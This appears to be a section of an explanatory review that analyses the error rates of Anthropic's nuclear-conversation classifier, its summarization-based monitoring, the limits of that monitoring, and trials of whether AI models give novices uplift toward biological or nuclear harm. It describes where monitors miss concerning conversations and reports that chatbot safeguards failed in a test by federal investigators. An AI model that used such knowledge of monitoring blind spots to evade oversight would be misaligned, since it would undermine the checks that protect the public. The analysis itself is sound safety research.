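In the published test, the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Anthropic took this to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

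The three figures reveal the mix of prompts. If p is the share of prompts that were concerning, the share of correct labels is

0.948p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.052p

Setting this equal to 0.962 gives p = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73 per cent. If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and 80 benign, and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of the concerning ones.

Eighty benign prompts are too few to support a strong claim about false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of benign prompts, it would still make no mistakes on 80 of them 45 per cent of the time (0.99 to the 80th power). At a rate of 3.7 per cent, it would make none about one time in 20, so by the usual statistical standard the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 4 per cent. The detection rate is also uncertain, because missing 11 or 12 prompts out of 220 is compatible with a true miss rate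 of 3 to 9 per cent.

The overall figure of 96.2 per cent is the least useful of the three because it depends on the mix of cases, as does the State Department program's agreement with its reviewers.

These margins account only for chance, and they apply to real conversations only if those resemble the test prompts. Anthropic called the test preliminary and acknowledged that real traffic was "more complex and surprising" than the prompts, which were clear examples. The company also refined the classifier over several rounds. If the final test included prompts used to guide those refinements, the results would look better than they should.

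### Rare conversations and false alarms

The classifier's two kinds of error are easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first reported that the tool had labelled 5.2 per cent of benign conversations as harmful, then corrected this to 5.2 per cent of harmful conversations labelled as benign. Nobody reviews a concerning conversation that the classifier misses. A false alarm may bring a harmless user under suspicion, and it causes over-refusal if the company blocks flagged conversations.

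As with the grading of models' answers, even a low false-alarm rate can make many of the flags wrong when concerning cases are rare. Suppose people have 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects and 1 per cent of them, or 1,000, are concerning. At the published detection rate, the classifier flags 948 of the concerning conversations. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 99,000 benign ones, it adds another 990. More than half of the 1,938 flagged conversations are then benign.

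Nobody has published the true share of concerning conversations or the false-alarm rate in actual use. The table shows how the outcome changes with these two rates, again assuming 100,000 conversations and a detection rate of 94.8 per cent.

| Share concerning | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 948 | 99 | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 948 | 990 | 49% |
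| 1% | 4% | 948 | 3,960 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |

The published test result is compatible with every false-alarm rate in the table. Anthropic would have needed to run about 3,000 benign prompts without a false alarm to show that the rate was below 0.1 per cent.

Missed conversations are harder to study than false alarms. In the example with 948 correct flags, the classifier misses 52 concerning conversations among the roughly 98,000 it does not flag. A reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations would more likely than not find none of the 52. To measure the miss rate in real use, a company would therefore have to read many thousands of private conversations, nearly all of them harmless.

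### How context corrected false alarms

After the test, Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of people's conversations with its Claude models. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic found that a further step, which summarised several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless.

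*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) described this technique. Anthropic first used it to monitor models that operate a computer on a user's behalf. A language model condenses each exchange, which may be as long as a book, into a few hundred words or word fragments about what the user wanted and what happened. The model then processes these summaries together, sometimes hundreds at once and usually all from one user, and produces a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns a level of harm and cites typical exchanges, so a human reviewer can check it against the originals.

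An ordinary classifier scores each exchange without considering the others. A question about how soon a country could build a bomb may look worrying alone, but less so alongside five questions about that morning's headlines. Context can also make a harmless-looking exchange look worse. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a model to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or defrauding its advertisers, and only the pattern of requests shows which.

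Summarising exchanges together could also help a company notice a mosaic effect across a series of questions. However, Anthropic described using summaries in the nuclear system on conversations that the classifier had already flagged. Used that way, summarising can clear a harmless conversation but cannot catch a concerning one that the classifier missed.

The summarising step could still make the flags far more useful. If it cleared 90 per cent of the 990 wrong flags in the earlier example and mistakenly cleared 5 per cent of the 948 correct ones, about 99 wrong flags and 901 correct ones would remain. Nine in ten flags would then be correct instead of one in two, but the system would miss about 47 more conversations. These rates are invented, because Anthropic has not said how many conversations the step cleared or how many it cleared by mistake.

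Members of Anthropic's safety staff compared summaries of computer-use exchanges with the originals and judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 per cent complete enough, for deciding whether harm was involved. Nuclear conversations may be harder to summarise, because a small technical difference can matter more.

Reading a person's conversations together also intrudes more on their privacy than scoring each one separately. A student writing a dissertation on a weapons programme could have exchanges flagged for months, and a reviewer might read a summary of the student's work. Sumers and colleagues say that Anthropic restricts access to the summaries as it does to the original text.

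Both steps are better suited to finding people with bad intentions than to finding accidental over-sharing. If a student asks why the fictional munitions factory exploded and the model includes the exact temperature, a system that judged the whole conversation could reasonably call it benign because the student's purpose is not concerning. A short summary might describe the user as studying an industrial accident and omit the temperature. To count such cases, a developer would need a classifier that checked answers to plainly benign questions for technical specifics that the questions did not require.

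### Criticism of the approach

Some critics object more broadly to how AI companies test safety. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare AI with nuclear systems, whose first risk analyses established how much risk society would accept. Governments have not yet agreed on such thresholds for AI. In a statement from the AI Now Institute, where both work, Khlaaf said that proven evaluation methods were being replaced by "vague claims of capabilities".

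Khlaaf and Myers West were writing about AI in defence and critical infrastructure, but their argument is also relevant to the nuclear classifier. Anthropic published a miss rate of 5.2 per cent without saying what rate would be acceptable. An engineer responsible for a reactor would set the limit first and then design a test large enough to show whether the system met it. A test with about 80 benign prompts falls well short of that standard.

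It is also hard to judge whether the indicators are complete. NNSA drew them up with the help of its red-teaming, and a public model has presumably learned little or nothing from classified documents. Such a model may fail to produce a dangerous answer because it lacks the knowledge, so its failure does not show that the testers tried every important kind of question. NNSA's experts can also draw on their own knowledge, which partly answers this objection, but nobody outside the project can check how much they did.

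*Mind the Gap* (2024) instead objects that attention to hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear misuse has crowded out discussion of how armed forces already use AI for surveillance and targeting. This argument about priorities may well be right about public debate, but it gives no reason to think that the classifier works badly.

Anthropic presented the classifier as an experimental addition to other safeguards. A missed conversation is not necessarily dangerous, because the model may have refused or given a harmless answer. Anthropic also reported that the classifier had caught deliberately concerning prompts from the company's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This shows that the system worked outside the prepared test, though prompts written to be concerning are probably fairly obvious.

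The project also addressed a problem that nuclear and AI specialists discussed at a February 2026 meeting, which dealt mostly with AI in the command of nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that several speakers thought the two communities did not yet share language, assumptions or incentives. One policy option from the meeting was to create regular channels for sharing information between government, developers and national laboratories. The list of indicators is a small working example of such sharing.

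### Later evidence from use

No developer seems to have published newer accuracy figures for a nuclear classifier. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but no other company has published results to compare with Anthropic's.

The best later figures concern biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a scan that Anthropic reported in August 2026. A Claude model searched about 133 million exchanges between contractors and Anthropic's models for harmful biological content and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 from ordinary use. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations they read were potentially dual-use.

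The scan illustrates the base-rate problem. It flagged about one transcript from ordinary use for every two million exchanges, a far lower rate than any in the table, yet none of those flags led to a clear case of misuse. The company could handle the false alarms easily because there were so few. But the contractors were paid to work with the models and may have made different requests than the public would. The reported figures also do not show how many harmful exchanges the scan missed.

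Anthropic made the opposite choice when it publicly released its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked. When the classifier flagged a question, a less capable model answered it, so a user whose question was wrongly flagged usually got a weaker answer instead of a refusal. In the company's tests, the retrained classifier of August 2026 cut switches to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. Unless the new version also lets harmful requests through, at least that share of the original switches was unnecessary. Anthropic had expected many false alarms and accepted them because it thought misuse could be catastrophic.

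Monitoring is useful only if a company can act on what it finds. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that it had given less priority to checking conversations after the fact for chemical and biological misuse because the results had not been "actionable enough". It relied more on classifiers that block an answer as the model produces it. The August scan suggests that later checks are still useful, because they let the company review past exchanges on which its blocking classifiers had not been running.

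Other reports from 2026 concern deliberate misuse and give no error rates. PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reported the company's statement that it had stopped several kinds of malicious activity, including research that could have led to biological weapons. Two months later, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that the safeguards of four leading chatbots, including Claude, had failed in a test by federal investigators.

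The nuclear classifier's future is uncertain because it depends on cooperation with the government. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). An NNSA spokesperson then said that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). It is unclear whether NNSA still checks the classifier's labels. Anthropic could keep using the list of indicators without the agency, but no official source would tell it when the list was out of date.

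## Whether written detail helps people do harm

To learn whether hazardous details in a model's answers help people do harm, researchers have to observe people attempting a task with and without those details. Counting the details or rating their severity does not show whether they help.

### What uplift compares

The right baseline for measuring uplift is what the same person could do with a search engine and a library. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, similarly count only what a model adds to internet search, open literature and community forums.

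A person can learn a task for the first time only once, so researchers usually divide volunteers into two groups at random and give only one group a model. If 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a 1.5-fold increase. The two figures can give very different impressions, since a rise from 1 to 2 per cent doubles the success rate but adds only one success per 100 people.

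The comparison also depends on which tools the group without a model can use. Many search engines now place an AI-written summary above their results, and recent trials have blocked these summaries for that group. Such trials measure how much language models add to web search without AI. A developer about to release another model needs to know how much it adds to the tools people already have, which will often be less than the trials measure.

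### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon without any classified information. Officials feared that more and more countries would acquire the bomb, and the experiment tested how far the next, unidentified one, which they called the "Nth country", could get with open literature. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Livermore had expected the work to take one year, but it took about three.

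The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified papers on the project, describes how the laboratory kept its knowledge out of the experiment. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers and get unclassified technical help, but they could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because an expert's raised eyebrow might have shown them they were on the wrong track.

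Nobody built the weapon, but Livermore's experts assessed the final design on paper in 1967, partly with computer programs that the physicists did not have. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told officials that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department notice called the design workable. Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had predicted an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

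The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) doubted this verdict in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*. He pointed out that censors had removed the parts of the report that would settle the question, and that a surviving sentence showed that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' figures. The papers released in 2025 weaken this objection a little, because in them Frank treats the success as an established fact, but the technical assessment is still secret.

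Even with a sound design, most of the work would have remained. A country would still have had to produce the nuclear material and make the parts, in plants that would employ several hundred people, according to the report. Frank said that the participants ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and he did not think that just any three physicists would have managed the design.

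The experiment had no comparison group, so it did not measure how much any particular text helped. If the physicists' design was sound, the experiment shows that very able people could produce such a design without secret documents. The Energy Department still withholds the list of open publications that the physicists used. The list would probably save a reader much of the searching, as a language model can.

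### Why text may not be enough

People who doubt that written detail helps much usually point to tacit knowledge (unwritten know-how). MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that such knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. If every experienced designer died without training a successor, a later generation would have to repeat something like the original invention, even if it had the documents.

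One of Mackenzie and Spinardi's historical cases is the Soviet Union, which in 1945 received documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs describing an American bomb in detail. According to their newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, some of Europe's best physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

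Missing know-how does not explain the whole delay. The Soviet Union also had to produce its nuclear material in a country devastated by war, and nobody can say how long the copy would have taken otherwise. The two sociologists also accepted that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, makes a similar case about biological weapons. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, she drew on interviews with people who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes and found that development was slow and expensive and rarely achieved the expected results. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes a Soviet weapon that one institute designed and a distant factory had to produce. The factory received samples and extensive written protocols but still needed five years. A visit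 by the designers filled the gaps in its staff's knowledge, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years.

The Soviet example suggests that a parameter can be much less useful outside the place where it was measured. In the fictional munitions factory, the safe temperature would depend on batch size and equipment, so another plant might need a different figure. But the Soviet factory had to make a reliable military weapon in bulk, and a small group that wanted to hurt people might settle for much less.

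### Whether a model can supply the know-how

Unlike a book, a model can explain a step again, suggest why an attempt failed and describe what a good result looks like. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that much of the know-how others call tacit can be put into words, and that models can already do this for a motivated user.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, object to treating all laboratory skill as one barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they sort skills by how long they take to learn. Simple manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it. Recognising common failures takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They think some routes to harm need only the basic skills, so inexperience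 offers less protection than people assume. Their evidence includes the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an international biology competition each year. Most of them probably have teachers and a working laboratory, which a person acting in secret may lack.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies to such arguments that novices cannot tell when a model is wrong, and that even correct instructions do not give them the skill to carry out a step or adapt it to their own equipment. Jia and colleagues agree that expert judgement is a barrier. They and Ouagrham-Gormley therefore disagree mainly about how much judgement a particular harmful act requires, and whether a model's advice is reliable enough to replace some of it. Trials with novices can test the second point.

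### Trials of plans and written answers

The earliest trials asked people to write plans. Gupta and colleagues summarise one that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. Fifteen teams planned a biological attack, using either the internet alone or the internet and a model from the summer of 2023. Experts found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans (p = 0.64). With so few teams, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

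Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger trial of an unreleased Amazon model, with 527 non-experts, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each kind of weapon, one group planned with the model and another with only a search engine. A third group planned with the search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Two technical and two operational experts rated each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model, and more experts joined when these four disagreed strongly.

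The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model significantly improved the same score both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. Each improvement also had to be at least a tenth of the rating scale. The model met this standard for one of the four kinds of weapon. After Amazon changed the training and filters, the model no longer met it in a repeat test.

The standard was strict, so the model may have helped in the other three cases without meeting it. A model that greatly improved new plans but not existing ones would have failed. In at least one field, the model had significant effects in opposite directions on new and existing plans.

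The trial also shows why the quality of an answer is a poor measure of uplift. Experts rated the model's instruction at least as good as an expert's in 68 per cent of the cases they assessed for one kind of weapon and 69 per cent for another, but the results met the standard for material uplift for only one of the two. Good instruction adds little if people can find equally good instruction with a search engine, or if they cannot use it to make a better plan.

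Models helped more when people answered set questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on paper or by computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several models from 2025 were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the question sets also had scores for experts, who could not use models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The novices with models did better than the experts on three of the four.

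The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so some participants may have been passing on a model's answers, sometimes making them worse, without learning to do anything themselves. Passing on answers would still matter in a real project if the obstacle was a decision a model could make. Zhang and colleagues warn that participants knew which condition they were in, which could have affected their effort, and that a few found some of the questions online.

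Anthropic's trials of models from 2025 also found notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. According to Zhang and colleagues, this finding contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They add that earlier trials of this sort were very small, with as few as 8 to 10 participants.

### Trials in a laboratory

Practical trials have found smaller and less certain effects. The largest, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five common tasks that have both medical and harmful uses. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed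 the results did not know who had used a model.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Estimated success on a typical task | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

Few people finished the core tasks, so the first result is compatible with the models having either cut the success rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been or more than doubled it. The trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The estimate for a typical task is more informative because it combines all five tasks, but the researchers chose that analysis after seeing the results.

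People with models did get further. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with models than without them. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reached a late step had usually passed the earlier ones too. Both groups rated a video site as more helpful than any single model, which fits the view that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

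Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent of people with models and 12 per cent of those without to finish the core tasks. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote in a commentary for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, that the result had led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. He also called it a snapshot of mid-2025 and said that nobody yet knew whether such trials overestimate or underestimate models' real-world effect.

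*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations, suggests that poor manual skill was only part of the problem. It examined a task that began with a choice participants could make entirely at a computer. The original count implied that 56 people with models had chosen correctly and that only 12 of them (21 per cent) had then succeeded at the bench. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41 per cent.

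The models had often given wrong advice about that choice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes. A new trial might therefore find more uplift. But the 41 per cent may overstate how well everyone else would do, because people who noticed or avoided bad advice may also have been more careful at the bench.

A smaller trial at the Los Alamos laboratory left similar uncertainty. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure. On the first attempt, three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference and four of the ten would have succeeded anyway, chance would produce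 a gap at least this large in the model's favour about 26 per cent of the time. Staff also helped participants who were stuck.

Some users at Los Alamos complained that the model's answers were too detailed and that sorting through them slowed their work. A novice may be unable to tell which of twenty specifics matters, while a trained reader can pick it out at once. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from models than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

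### From long assistance to one stray detail

All these trials tested extended help that the models gave willingly. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues were trying to complete the task and sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, whereas a student who asks why a factory exploded receives one answer and has no such aim. If weeks of help from mid-2025 models raised a novice's success on a typical task by at most about 2.6 times, one temperature in a history answer would usually help the same novice much less.

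This reasoning is less reassuring about readers who already have most of what they need. If the Nth Country physicists had been stuck on a single value, a sentence that supplied it might have saved them months. A detail could also help through the mosaic effect, by completing what a reader had already gathered. The notebooks suggest the same, since one wrong choice stopped many participants who had a full laboratory and weeks to spend. One correct detail at the right moment might have helped them more than a long tutorial. The trials with novices did not test this, because nobody gave a participant one isolated fact and measured the effect.

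### What a direct experiment would compare

Researchers could use a harmless craft to test how much a stray technical detail helps. For example, volunteers could try to make glossy chocolate that snaps cleanly. Everyone would have a search engine. One group would get nothing else, a second would also read an explanation of why a chocolate factory lost a season's stock, including the mechanism, and a third would read the same explanation with the working temperature added. The difference in results between the second and third groups would measure the effect of the temperature detail. Comparing the third group with the first would also include the benefit of the explanation, which a student is supposed to get.

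The researchers should run the experiment twice, once with a temperature that any search would reveal and once with an unusual recipe whose temperature appears only deep in an old manual. The results might look like these invented ones:

| What participants had | Success when the value was easy to find | Success when it was hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine only | 40% | 10% |
| Search engine and explanation without the value | 44% | 15% |
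| Search engine and explanation with the value | 45% | 30% |

Here the detail adds 1 percentage point when people can easily look it up and 15 points when they cannot. A result like this would support judging a detail by how hard it is to find and count against the rule that a model may repeat anything already public. If the detail added little in both cases, developers would have less reason to worry about parameters in historical answers.

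Romero-Severson and colleagues list qualities that a good test task needs, and most of them apply here. The task must be safe even when people do it wrong. It should be hard enough that few people succeed without help, so that researchers can detect uplift. Researchers should divide it into stages that a participant can attempt separately, and score each stage by measurement instead of opinion, for example by using a machine to measure how glossy chocolate is.

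Some volunteers should learn about the task only after reading the explanation, to test whether a curious reader notices and remembers a value that seemed irrelevant at the time. Volunteers who know the task beforehand better represent someone with bad intentions who comes across the same text. Half of each group could be trained confectioners, to test whether a single figure helps skilled people more than beginners. Another group could read an explanation with a false temperature, because models sometimes invent figures, and a wrong figure stated confidently might hinder people.

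Romero-Severson and colleagues advise against designing uplift studies around statistical significance, because people vary too much and laboratory trials are usually small. Their advice makes sense for a procedure that takes days of supervised work, but a single detail is likely to have a small effect, which a few careful observations could not distinguish from luck. By the usual standards (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), detecting a rise from 15 to 30 per cent would take about 120 people in each group, and a rise from 15 to 20 per cent would take about 900. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million for 153 people over eight weeks, but a trial of a task that takes one afternoon could include far more people for the same money.
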